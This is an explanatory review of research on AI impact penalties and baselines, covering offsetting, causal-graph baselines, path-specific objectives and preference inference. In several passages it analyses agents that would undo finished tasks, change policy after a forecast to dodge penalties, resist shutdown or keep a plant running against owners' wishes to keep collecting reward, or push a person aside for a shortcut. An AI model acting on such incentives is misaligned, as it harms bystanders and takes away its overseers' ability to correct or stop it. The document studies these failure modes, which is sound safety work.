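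Armstrong commented on Krakovna's post that her examples show the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if what it now wants its later self to do differs from what its later self will want to do. While the agent is inside the house, the comparison world has an intact vase, so a plan that includes closing the door has less impact than one that doesn't. Once the agent is outside, the comparison world has a broken vase, and closing the door no longer reduces the impact.

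Whether this makes the agent change its mind depends on how it plans. Closing the door won't recover the 5 points, so an agent that adds up all its future penalties before leaving home plans from the start to leave the door open. An agent that judges whole plans against its current baseline, and chooses again at every step, will leave home intending to close the door but will then walk away without closing it.

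Lindner and colleagues criticise the forecast for assuming that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. If the agent jumps, for example, the forecast leaves out any preparation for landing. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is currently following. If that policy includes closing the door, the vase stays intact in the forecast made after the agent opens it.

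With the numbers above and a penalty that counts only losses, an agent would score 19 if it commits to closing the door and 15 if it commits to leaving it open. But it could score 20 by going out with a policy of closing the door and then changing that policy. It would avoid the penalty for opening the door, because the forecast included closing it, and it would save the 1 point of effort, but the vase would break. Lindner and colleagues' suggestion therefore works only if the agent keeps to the policy used in the forecast. If the penalty counts any change and the baseline forecast still assumes inaction, even an agent that keeps to its policy does better by leaving the door open, which scores 15, than by closing it, which scores 14.

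There is also a reason to assume that the agent does nothing more. Turner wanted impact measures to penalize plans that would do great damage if someone switched the agent off halfway through. His example was an agent that juggles bombs, which has little impact as long as it catches them all. A forecast based on the agent's own policy would assume that it keeps catching them, whereas an inaction rollout assumes that it stops and the bombs fall. Seen this way, the penalty for opening the door reflects a real risk, because someone might switch the agent off before it closes the door.

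### Turner and Filan on whether to offset at all

In 2018 Turner published a list of properties that an impact measure should have. One was that the measure should give the agent no incentive to offset its own effects. Filan disagreed, and the two discussed it at length in online comments.

Filan thought that an agent should try to undo any radical changes it has made to the world. In one of his examples, an agent turns the Earth into diamond mines, notices that no humans are left, and decides to bring them back. In another, an agent's plan for cooling a data centre would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere, but the agent could easily build machines to return it to normal.

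Turner replied that the agent should not turn the Earth into mines at all. He argued that a measure that counted this plan as low-impact because of the clean-up at the end would allow almost anything. He wanted to measure impact throughout the agent's actions, not only by comparing the start with the end. He found the nitrogen plan more reasonable, provided nothing went wrong with the machines. Filan agreed that no agent should carry out the diamond mine plan without consulting people in detail. But he said that an agent that had already built the mines should clean up, and that a measure that discouraged this would be flawed.

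Turner also worried that offsetting requires value judgements, because an agent can't offset everything and has to choose. Another commenter pointed out that people would want the agent to offset the extra nitrogen but not their own knowledge that the agent exists, and that this choice already depends on human values. Turner proposed that the agent avoid such judgements by not offsetting and instead making plans whose parts are low-impact as well as the whole. He asked how a measure that favoured offsetting could decide what to offset without a value judgement. Filan said that he didn't know, and that he had become more pessimistic about whether any sensible impact measure was possible.

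Turner expected that a low-impact plan would usually exist anyway. A chauffeur has to correct the car's course constantly, and each correction might incur a penalty. But an agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action, and the car would then brake at red lights without further help. As with the spring on the door, the agent arranges the correction before it takes the dangerous step. If the designer raises the agent's impact allowance in small steps, as Turner recommends, the first plan that achieves the goal should have little unnecessary impact.

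Filan answered that some tasks may need correction later. He imagined an agent whose task is to create a new species, which will spread too far unless the agent talks it out of doing so. Turner suggested designing a species that doesn't spread. Filan replied that this might not be possible, and that a good method should work even then. He also worried about accidents, such as a faulty part in the agent or an earthquake. After an accident, a stepwise agent has no reason to bring the world back towards normal, whereas an agent that compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start has one.

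Turner doubted that an agent should try to repair its own mistakes. If its model of the world was bad enough to cause an accident, its repairs might be bad too, so it should stop and let people fix the damage. Filan agreed for cases where people are already moving to shut the agent down, but he pointed out that they may take a while to understand what has happened. He also noted that not every accident comes from a bad model, since an agent can understand earthquakes well and still be unable to predict the next one.

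Turner's advice is sound when the agent doesn't understand what went wrong and people have time to step in. It doesn't work in the red-light example, where the agent understands the danger and nobody else can brake in time. Much of the disagreement arises because Turner was mainly concerned with what an agent should be willing to start, and Filan with what it should do once a harm is under way.

A penalty that applies at every step while the harm lasts can discourage the harm and still reward repairing it. Suppose that, under the initial inaction baseline, the agent loses 5 points for each step that a river is polluted. It loses 50 points if it pollutes the river for ten steps, but only 20, plus the effort of cleaning, if it cleans the river after four. The agent then has a reason to avoid even temporary pollution and to end any it has caused. Turner wondered whether the agent could recalculate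 its past impacts, and Filan thought that comparing its actual history with inaction since the start would solve the problem. But that comparison also gives the agent a reason to undo its finished task.

### Preventing, reversing and compensating for harm

If the agent in Filan's example repopulates the Earth, the new people will not be the ones who died. Whether it has cleaned up depends on what counts as making up for a harm. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson distinguish several possibilities using the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick above Gemma's foot. He can catch the brick before it lands, which prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot, he can pay her hospital bills and help her at home, which compensates her. Or he can donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which helps other people but not Gemma.

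To describe an agent that cleans up after itself, we also need the idea of *reversal*, which means restoring what the agent has damaged. A filter on a power plant prevents pollution. Removing the plant's ash from a river reverses the pollution, at least if the fish are still alive. Paying a farmer compensates him for damage that remains, and cleaning a different river benefits somebody else.

John and colleagues discuss a case by Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity that shows which of these a penalty might accept. A man goes boating on one river, which releases toxins that put people downstream at risk of death. He removes the same amount of toxin from another river, which flows past a different town. Suppose the amount is 3 units. The result depends on how the penalty adds up the changes:

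| What the penalty adds up | Impact of polluting one river | Impact of polluting one and cleaning the other |
|---|---|---|
| Total toxin in both rivers | 3 | 0 |
| Increases in toxin, river by river | 3 | 3 |
| Any change in toxin, river by river | 3 | 6 |

A penalty based on the total assigns no impact to the exchange, even though the people downstream of the boat are in more danger than before. Cleaning the other river doesn't reduce a penalty that counts increases separately, and it raises one that counts any change. All three penalties allow prevention, since a boat that releases no toxin has an impact of 0. Under the initial inaction baseline, they also allow reversal, because the impact returns to 0 once the polluted river is clean again.

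Relative reachability and attainable utility both make every term non-negative before adding them up, so a gain on one term can't cancel a loss on another. But gains and losses can still cancel within a single term. If one of attainable utility's extra reward functions rewards the total number of clean rivers, dirtying one river and cleaning another leaves that term unchanged. Similarly, if a measure counts only total deaths, the agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved leaves the count unchanged.

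None of the three penalties in the table gives the agent a reason to compensate anyone. Paying the farmer doesn't change the amount of toxin in a river. If the penalty also counted any change in the farmer's bank balance, paying him would increase the penalty. Compensation could lower a penalty only if the penalty measured the damage and the payment in the same units, and then the agent could pollute as much as it liked as long as it paid. Someone who wants the farmer compensated has to make compensation part of the task or impose it as a separate rule.

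Carbon offsetting is harder to classify. A passenger flies from London to Bangkok and pays for trees that absorb as much carbon as the flight emitted. Several philosophers, including John Broome and William MacAskill, have argued that this prevents the harm, because the total carbon in the air ends up the same. John and colleagues disagree because the weather is chaotic. Emissions over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo Basin in June change the weather in different ways. Decades later, storms will strike at different times and places, so the emissions will harm different people from those the trees spare. In their view, typical carbon offsetting is like the exchange between the two rivers. They accept that a filter on a factory chimney prevents harm, because the carbon never enters the air.

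This argument may rule out too much. If moving a few kilograms of carbon dioxide changes who suffers from future storms, so do countless ordinary activities, and hardly anyone could act without harming strangers. One response is to look at risks instead of outcomes. The flight slightly raises everyone's risk and the trees lower it again, so nobody is in more danger than before.

John and colleagues reply with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which reduces each person's risk by as much as her shots increased it, but she has still acted wrongly. The comparison with carbon offsetting is questionable, however, because the mercenary meant to kill people and the passenger did not mean to cause storms. Anyone who thinks this difference in intention matters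 can condemn the mercenary without condemning the passenger.

The designer of an impact penalty faces the same choice between outcomes and risks. According to Lindner and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein argued for comparing probabilities rather than predicted courses of events, because in a chaotic world any two courses of events will differ greatly. Such a penalty could allow carbon offsetting, since offsetting returns the risks to their earlier level. If the penalty were based only on each person's risk, it would also allow the mercenary's vest.

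John and colleagues also give a general argument against exchanges that harm some people and protect others. Suppose that at least one wrong act can be offset, meaning that protecting others makes it permissible, and that a tiny increase in how wrong an act is never determines whether it can be offset. If wrong acts form a continuous scale from trivial to terrible, we can move up the scale in tiny steps until even arson with a family inside the house can be offset. A penalty on total harm has this problem, because enough lives saved elsewhere will cancel any number of deaths. A designer can prevent this by limiting the harm the agent may offset. The exact limit would be arbitrary, but we accept the same arbitrariness in speed limits.

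## Proposed rules for telling task effects from by-products

A sensible agent removes its ash from a river but doesn't put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, although both actions would reverse something it did. Most authors who discuss offsetting explain the difference with the rule that an agent should undo an effect only if the effect is not part of its objective. Krakovna, posting as Vika, attributes the tradeoff between the baselines to the difficulty of identifying which effects are part of the objective. A person who knows the purpose of the task can apply the rule immediately, but an agent needs it in a form it can compute.

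### Paying the agent while the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues recommended keeping the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the finished state instead of the act. In the vase test, the agent would get 1 point at every step while the vase is intact.

The payment has to be large enough. Suppose the task is done and n steps remain. Let ρ be the reward for each step in which the task stays done, d the deviation that the agent would remove by undoing it, and c the effort of undoing it. If the agent leaves the task done, it collects n(ρ − βd). If it undoes the task at once, it loses c and after that gains and loses nothing. It therefore leaves the task done when

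ρ > βd − c/n

Suppose a whole vase adds 2 points to the penalty at every step, undoing the rescue takes 7 points of effort, and 14 steps remain. Any reward above 1.5 points per step then keeps the agent from undoing the rescue. With 1,400 steps remaining, the threshold rises to 1.995. When many steps remain, the effort hardly matters, and the reward per step has to exceed roughly the penalty per step that the agent would save by undoing the task.

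An agent rewarded for the finished state of having the shopping is still free to close the front door, because that state doesn't depend on whether the door is open.

The power plant is harder, because the condition applies separately to every benefit that the agent can undo separately. Suppose the agent earns 8 points per step while the houses have electricity. With β at 1, the electricity adds 6 points to the penalty, including 1 for the clinic's cold vaccines. Switching off the plant would save 6 points but lose 8, so the agent keeps it running. Cutting only the clinic's line would save 1 point and lose none, because the reward depends only on the houses. Raising the reward from 8 to 800 wouldn't change that, so the vaccines are safe only if the designer has thought of the clinic.

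### What a continuing reward also pays for

Lindner and colleagues object to this approach because a state in which the task is done can still have bad side effects. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be high enough to make it pursue that state and ignore the damage.

How serious the problem is depends on how well the designer can estimate the penalty. A cautious designer who isn't sure that the electricity adds exactly 6 points to the penalty might set the reward at 20. If no filter exists, the agent will then run the plant with up to 14 points' worth of smoke per step, compared with 1 point's worth at a reward of 7. The extra reward meant to protect the electricity therefore also lets the agent pollute more. The objection is weaker where a filter is available. If a filter takes 1 point per step off the agent's score and removes 3 points' worth of smoke,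 the agent fits it whether the reward is 7 or 20. The danger comes from by-products that the agent can avoid only by giving up some of the finished task.

Many tasks also have no finished state. A courier agent, for example, receives a reward for each parcel it delivers and never finishes. To protect its deliveries in the same way, the designer would have to keep rewarding the agent for each parcel as long as that parcel stays with its recipient. After a thousand deliveries, the agent would receive a thousand rewards at every step.

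The remaining objection is that such an agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it keeps collecting reward after it has completed its task. This is hard to avoid because the condition on ρ requires the reward for a lasting benefit to exceed the penalty at each step. If the agent collects nothing while it is switched off, it loses the difference at every step it spends off. With a reward of 20, a penalty of 6 and a thousand steps to go, it would lose 14,000 points.

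A designer could try to remove the difference by giving the agent a one-time reward for finishing the plant, then a reward per step exactly equal to the penalty on the electricity. The agent would then gain nothing by staying on, and it wouldn't undo the task if undoing it took even slight effort. But the designer would need to know exactly how much weight the penalty gives to the electricity and all its consequences, and a designer who knew that could leave those effects out of the penalty instead.

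### Restarting the baseline when the reward arrives

The initial inaction baseline also becomes less useful with time. Krakovna said on AXRP that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted differs more and more from the actual one, until the comparison no longer seems relevant. An agent that has run a power plant for thirty years would still compare the valley with one that never had the plant.

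This baseline is also technically inconvenient because it depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Standard reinforcement learning is simplest when the penalty depends only on the previous state, which researchers call the Markov property. Vika suggests either drawing a single comparison state at random from a forecast of inaction, or applying one penalty at the start for the difference between a forecast of the agent's policy and a forecast of inaction. Applying the whole penalty at the start would bring back an old problem. If the agent later discovered that its warm water was killing fish, moving the outlet would not reduce the penalty it had already received.

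When designers can't reward the finished state, Krakovna proposes restarting the baseline each time the agent receives the task reward. The comparison world then starts from the state in which the agent earned the reward, and the agent does nothing in it afterward. In the vase test, the baseline restarts when the agent lifts the vase off the belt. The vase then stays whole in the comparison world too, so putting it back on the belt would raise the penalty.

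She assumes that rewards are rare and come only for the task itself. Programmers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, and each of these would restart the baseline. If an agent earned a point for every girder, the baseline would restart at every girder, which comes close to the stepwise baseline. With no reward at all, the baseline would never restart and would remain initial inaction.

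The weakness is that by-products present at the restart are included in the comparison world from then on, so the agent is no longer penalized for them. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step the plant's ash lies in the river, and would lose 8 points by removing it. If the turbines start in three steps and the reward arrives with them, the agent loses only 6 points by leaving the ash. The penalty then stops because the comparison world's river also contains ash.

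Vika's post solves part of this by adding inaction rollouts at each restart, so that the penalty also covers effects the agent's earlier actions have yet to cause. If the forecast shows ash in the river for another 50 steps, at a penalty of 2 points per step, the agent will clean the river before it starts the turbines.

A forecast can't include what the agent learns afterwards. If a good filter comes on the market a year later, the comparison world already includes the smoke, so the agent has no reason to buy the filter. If the penalty counts any change, the agent has a reason not to buy it. The company can reduce the problem by withholding the reward until an inspector confirms that the road and the ash are gone, much as clients often hold back the last instalment on a building contract. This suits a one-off job with a clear handover. If the agent earns its reward hourly, the baseline also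 resets every hour, and whatever the plant has already released counts as normal.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the simpler alternative. It considers both inaction baselines and chooses the stepwise one, for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues. Its penalty counts only harmful changes, so it neither discourages nor rewards cleaning up.

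### Reading the line off a causal graph

Lindner and colleagues propose a baseline that itself separates task effects from by-products. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The consequences of the task are the points downstream of the goal. The baseline would stop the agent from interfering with these and leave it free to undo everything else.

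Strictly, Lindner and colleagues mention only the goal's "children", the points one arrow away. But whether the clinic's vaccines are one arrow away from the electricity or three depends on how finely somebody draws the graph, so it makes sense to protect everything downstream. A simple graph of the power plant has these arrows:

- building work → temporary road → finished plant → plant running
- plant running → electricity delivered → lit houses
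- electricity delivered → cold vaccines at the clinic
- plant running → smoke → illness downwind
- plant running → warm water → dead fish

The protected effects depend on which point the designer names as the goal.

| Goal | Agent must leave alone | Agent may undo |
|---|---|---|
| Plant running | Lit houses, cold vaccines, smoke, illness, warm water, dead fish | Temporary road |
| Electricity delivered | Lit houses, cold vaccines | Temporary road, smoke, illness, warm water |
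| Cold vaccines at the clinic | The vaccines and whatever follows from them | Temporary road, smoke, illness, warm water, lit houses |

If the goal is "plant running", the smoke is downstream and the rule protects it along with the electricity. If the goal is "electricity delivered", the smoke sits on a separate branch and the agent may clean it up. A goal that is too narrow causes the opposite error. An agent that works only for the vaccines may darken the houses. (In every row the agent also has to keep whatever the goal still depends on, so it may dig up the road but not the turbines.)

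The company's instruction to build a power plant is closest to the top row, so a graph helps only after someone has worked out what the plant is for. Given the right goal, the graph can separate effects that a cruder exemption treats alike, such as the owners' surprise at their pink cars and the spread of the self-copying machines that painted them. If the goal is "cars are pink", the surprise is downstream of it, but the spread is not, because the machines would keep copying themselves whatever colour the cars were.

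Under the rule, the agent must also leave alone any harm that results from achieving a well-chosen goal. Once houses have electricity, for example, some people will buy electric heaters, and some of the heaters will start fires. The same outcome can also depend on both the goal and a by-product. The farmer's harvest improves because electricity drives his irrigation pump, and suffers because soot settles on his crops. Since the harvest depends on the electricity, the agent must leave it alone. Filtering the smoke would change the harvest, so the rule forbids that too. To handle this case correctly, a rule has to distinguish the paths by which an effect arises.

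### Ignoring what travels along certain paths

Researchers already study agents' incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs that mark the agent's decision and its utility. According to *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable that lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility. In the paper's example, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has this incentive over how green the grass is, but not over the weather. The weather matters to him, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it.

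An agent rewarded for delivering electricity has a control incentive over the plant but not over the smoke or the clinic's vaccines, as with the formal tests of intention. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds a wider category, the impact incentive, which covers variables the agent will affect, intentionally or not, and so would include both smoke and vaccines. Neither kind of incentive is enough to distinguish a welcome consequence from pollution without also checking which effects result from achieving the goal.

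Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to train an agent that ignores particular paths. They are concerned with *delicate* parts of the world, for which it is hard to write a reward and which an agent could easily harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let Z be the delicate part, a an action the agent is considering and a₀ a default action. The agent scores the action by

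E[U | a, with Z as it would be under a₀]

It counts everything the action achieves except what the action achieves by changing Z.

In their first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 point. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and gets 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the short route whatever it does. Under that assumption, pushing the person wouldn't clear the way, so the agent takes the long route.

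Farquhar and colleagues also tested a fallible version that makes a random move 10% of the time. When it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way because the path is now clear. The researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage. After an 11-point deduction for barging, which the agent itself never sees, the fallible version averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −1.

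The test world has no action for pulling the person out. Even if it had one, the path-specific objective would give the agent no reason to use it, because the method only removes an incentive to use the person's position as a means.

This matches the difference between the two companies that made smoke. Suppose a designer marks smoke as delicate. The company that burns tyres to drive the farmer away earns its reward through the smoke, so its agent would no longer gain anything by burning tyres. The power company's agent never used the smoke for anything, so its scores would not change and it would keep producing smoke.

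An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues illustrates the same limit. They simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes shift towards whatever they see. By default, the system encouraged users to develop more predictable tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method makes an agent safe only where the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, which isn't true of the air downwind of a power plant.

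### A comparison world with electricity but no plant

The same technique may be more useful in the impact penalty than in the task reward. Lindner and colleagues give no formula for their causal baseline, but one way to build it is to take the world in which the agent does nothing and add electricity to the houses, without a plant, from the day it arrives in reality. The lit houses and cold vaccines then appear in both worlds and add nothing to the penalty. The smoke appears only in the actual world, so it does add to the penalty. The farmer's pump runs in both worlds, but soot falls on his crops only in the actual one, so the penalty counts the damage to his harvest and ignores the benefit of the pump.

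This would solve a problem with the penalty weight β. When electricity changed the world by 30 units, no value of β made the agent run a plant with a filter. The altered baseline removes those 30 units from the comparison. Running no plant then scores 0, running one without a filter scores 10 − 3β, and running one with a filter scores 9. Any β above 1/3 makes the agent run the plant with a filter, and the designer doesn't need to know how much the electricity changes the world. If the agent later switched the plant off, the houses would be dark in the actual world and lit in the comparison world, so the large effect of the electricity would now count against switching the plant off.

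One difficulty with this construction is that the agent has to predict a world in which electricity arrives from nowhere, and people in that world might reasonably start looking for the source. Like the starting-state baseline, it also gives the agent a reason to keep the plant open against its owner's wishes if the company decides to close it, because the comparison world still has electricity. To prevent that, the comparison world would have to include the company's decision as well. The house fires remain exempt because they follow from the electricity itself.

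Every version also needs a causal graph. Farquhar and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that deciding which of them are delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Experiments alone can't determine how much of an outcome is due to a given path, except for effects within a single step, but in a simulation the designer can calculate it.

In more recent causal work, someone still has to distinguish task effects from by-products. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis of incentives with causal diagrams descriptive, meaning that it shows what the agent has an incentive to do in a given graph. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an action with side effects as one that, compared with doing nothing, changes the probabilities for some external component, such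 as a database or a ledger, in a way that the agent can't freely and instantly reverse. A contract lists the components that count. A payment counts as such an action even if the user asked for it, so the definition finds consequential actions but doesn't sort their effects into wanted and unwanted.

Two other approaches rely on judgement at the time of action. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) adds a causal influence diagram of the user's request to a language model's prompt and tells the model to look for risks in it. A model that knows what power plants are for might identify the goal more accurately than a literal reading of the instruction would.

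*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead has the agent optimise only its immediate reward, which includes approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the state its action leads to, but not over later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one over all of them. A MONA agent wouldn't dismantle a plant now to save on penalties next year. It also wouldn't remove ash now for the sake of next year's fish unless the overseer approved of removing it, so the overseer would have to know which effects to keep.

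### Inventions whose benefits nobody can list

Daniel Filan's examples of a cancer cure and the internet are hard for all of these proposals to handle. A designer using a continuing reward would need to protect each later benefit that the agent could cut off separately. For example, someone who commissioned the internet for sharing research papers would have had to foresee video calls between grandparents and grandchildren.

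Restarting the baseline works better for unforeseen benefits. Once the internet exists in the comparison world, people there go on to use it, so the agent has no reason to stop people using it in the actual world. Krakovna mentioned this option in her answer to Filan, but called it "a bit hacky" and noted that it requires a recognisable state in which the task is complete. The restarted baseline would also include the by-products of building the network, along with its uses.

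With a causal graph, the designer doesn't have to list the benefits if the agent can predict them. However, the agent can't place a use on the graph if it can't foresee it, and for a general-purpose tool the graph no longer separates good effects from bad ones. The smoke was easy to separate from the cold vaccines because it came from the furnace rather than from the electricity. But online fraud and online medical advice both come from people using the internet. Both are downstream of the same goal, often along nearly the same path, so a rule that protects one also protects the other.

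Krakovna had no good answer to Filan's question on AXRP. She said the problem was open in theory as well as in practice. She thought someone might still find a better baseline, but also that there might be no elegant one and designers would have to pick something "not too bad in practice".

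## Whether the line can be drawn without human preferences

A causal graph helps only after someone has told the agent what the power plant is for. The researchers who proposed impact penalties hoped that an agent would need less information about what people want. Human values are complicated and hard to write down, but it seemed that a programmer could define "change little" without mentioning people. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a general concept of low impact that would stop even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world extensively. Krakovna described such research on the AXRP podcast as "minimalistic value alignment", in which the agent might not do exactly what people want but would at least avoid disasters such as turning the Earth into paperclips.

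The hope depends on most large changes being bad ones, so it fails wherever a small change does more harm than a large one.

### Poison, oxygen and free carbon capture

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the plant's output, and it can choose among several reactions, each with its own waste products. The designer adds a penalty on the mass of waste released, compared with a world in which the plant is idle. Some of the waste, such as oxygen, is harmless, and some is toxic.

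Suppose that an agent running a plant can choose between two reactions that each earn 10 points an hour, and that it loses β points for each kilogram of gas released. One reaction releases 2 kilograms of poison gas an hour and scores 10 − 2β, while the other releases 50 kilograms of oxygen and scores 10 − 50β. The agent chooses the poison for any β between 0 and 5, and above 5 it does better to shut the plant. If the oxygen reaction earned 12 points instead, an agent with no penalty would choose it. A β between about 0.04 and 5 would make the agent switch to the poison, so the penalty would cause the pollution.

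The designer could weight each kilogram by its toxicity. But a substance is toxic because it harms something, so the designer has to decide whose health counts. A table of toxicities therefore contains a little information about human preferences, though hardly anything controversial.

Mass is also an unusually crude measure of impact. A count of lost options might reflect dead fish and sick workers, so the example does not show that every measure that ignores human preferences fails.

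The opposite error is to discourage a benefit. Lindner and colleagues suppose that the agent discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost alongside its other work. It should do so, but the penalty encourages it not to. Even a penalty that counts only losses would give it no reason to act. Lindner and colleagues concede that very good surprises may be unlikely. This error is also less serious than the one in the poison example, since an agent that passes up a benefit leaves people no worse off than if it had never found it.

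### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) gives an example that is also a problem for the more refined measures. A robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands at the front of the pool. If the robot takes the fastest route, it kicks the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water.

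Whether the robot can reverse the spill depends on what people care about. If they care about the rough quantity of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, nobody can restore them. Armstrong suggests the water might be ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died.

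One commenter thought that attainable utility might sort these cases without any information about preferences. Most of the measure's extra reward functions don't depend on particular molecules, so spilling the water costs them roughly the effort of replacing it. An expensive salt mixture would then carry a larger penalty than tap water. This seems right for the factory's water, but not for the widow's:

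| Contents of the bucket | Effort of replacing what most goals could use | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | Almost none | Kick it if that saves time |
| Water balanced for a factory | High | Leave it alone |
| The husband's last bath water | Almost none | Leave it alone |

Another commenter proposed judging a spill by its later consequences. If a nuclear reactor will explode unless the salts in the industrial water are right, spilling that water leads to an enormous release of energy, which the robot can predict without asking what anyone values. This also explains why the industrial water matters, but losing the bath water releases no energy. It leads mainly to grief, which is large only by a standard that counts the widow's feelings.

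The robot might avoid the bucket in every case. Turner pointed out that there is no real risk in leaving it alone. Armstrong agreed about this pool, but said that the policy fails in general because almost any action is a large and irreversible loss by *some* standard, so an agent that respects every possible standard can't do anything.

Armstrong had made the same argument earlier in 2019, in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, using the example of an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them switch on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either switches on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the designers can't remember which. Starting the war is the low-impact choice by a standard that treats a yellow light as an unspeakable disaster. A commenter replied that an AI that divides up the world in a natural way would probably not consider such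 a standard reasonable. Armstrong agreed that the standard is unreasonable, but said his point was that someone has to define "reasonable", at least in part.

Krakovna proposed handling the bucket example with two kinds of weight. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designer can lower the weight on the whole penalty so that the robot kicks the bucket. If the water is precious, the designer can give more weight to states in which the water is still there. She added that impact measures may use some information about preferences, provided they need less of it than an agent that learns human values in general. Armstrong replied that they fully agreed.

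### Whether preventing catastrophe needs less

Rohin Shah, who has worked on how agents can learn human preferences, doubts that a measure can ignore values and still be useful. In his view, either the concept of impact already contains values, or the measure will fail to prevent some catastrophe, or it will stop the agent from doing anything worthwhile. One of his examples is a world where people care so much about human superiority at Go that a program able to beat the champions would be a catastrophe. A measure that ignores what people care about can't distinguish that world from ours.

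Turner answered that human goals aren't like that. A program that wins at Go leaves people able to switch it off and carry on, whereas a catastrophe destroys their ability to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna told AXRP that she pretty much agrees with Shah, and that a measure probably can't be useful without any information about values.

The argument continued in the comments on Krakovna's post, in an exchange about the pedestrian and the pigeon. Armstrong thought the example showed a need for more "semantic structure", meaning information about what the things in the world are and which differences between them matter. Krakovna thought a count of lost options could handle it. Koen Holtman, another researcher, described a harder case, in which a vehicle must drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite ideas about how these lives compare, and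 he asked whether anyone could reproduce those ideas by tuning the constants in a count of lost options.

A small calculation supports his doubt. Suppose a model of the world records only whether one person and one pigeon are alive, which gives four states. Killing the person makes two of the four unreachable, and so does killing the pigeon, so relative reachability gives both deaths the same penalty, 2/4. The person's death counts for more only if the model records more about people than about pigeons, or if the designer gives extra weight to the states in which the person is alive. Krakovna replied to Holtman that she had never meant to say such structure is unnecessary. She would like to use as little of it as possible, but thinks impact measures probably can't do without it.

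Turner separated two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop a highly capable AI from seeking power on a catastrophic scale. He thinks that if this has a clean solution, the solution won't need semantic structure, presumably because power helps with nearly every goal, so a measure can detect a gain in power without knowing which goals people have. The other purpose is to prevent ordinary side effects, such as breaking a vase, or killing ten cats when killing two pigeons would have been enough. Turner thinks a measure can prevent many of these without semantic structure, but that a full solution needs it for two reasons. Some comparisons, such as cats against pigeons, depend on values, and some damage, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, is too far away to affect what the agent could achieve.

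Others dispute even the claim about power. Holtman thinks that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two parties with different goals compete in the same world, so a good account has to represent each of them. Turner replied that it should be enough for the AI not to gain much power itself. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, worried about a more gradual failure, in which AI makes the world so complex and fast-moving that people can no longer steer it. He asked in what sense this outcome has more impact than the help people wanted from AI.

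This dispute matters less than it seems for the power plant. Smoke is an ordinary side effect, and illness downwind may not reduce the plant agent's abilities. For this kind of harm, Armstrong, Holtman, Krakovna and Turner all accept that the agent needs some information about what people value, though they differ about how much.

### Inferring preferences from how people left things

The agent can get some of this information by looking around. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a pristine carpet. People must have been walking around it on purpose, so a robot can reasonably infer that it should do the same.

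Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the house for some time before the robot arrives. She usually takes the better action when the difference matters to her and acts almost at random when it doesn't. The robot then does the following:

1. It considers possible preferences θ, which are weights on features such as the number of broken vases.
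2. For each θ, it simulates the histories that could have led to the house as it now stands, s₀, and adds up their probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).
3. It picks the θ that makes the present state most probable, after allowing for its prior assumptions.
4. It adds these inferred preferences to the reward for its own task, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short paths, one of which goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each path half the time, and the chance that it survives ten crossings is 1 in 1,024. If she cares, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase after ten crossings is therefore strong evidence that she wants it intact.

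Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in small gridworlds:

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change from the starting state | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train moving on a track | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples to pick, with no task reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
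| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Passed | Partly | Partly | Passed |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits the train | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase that Alice had no reason to go near | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

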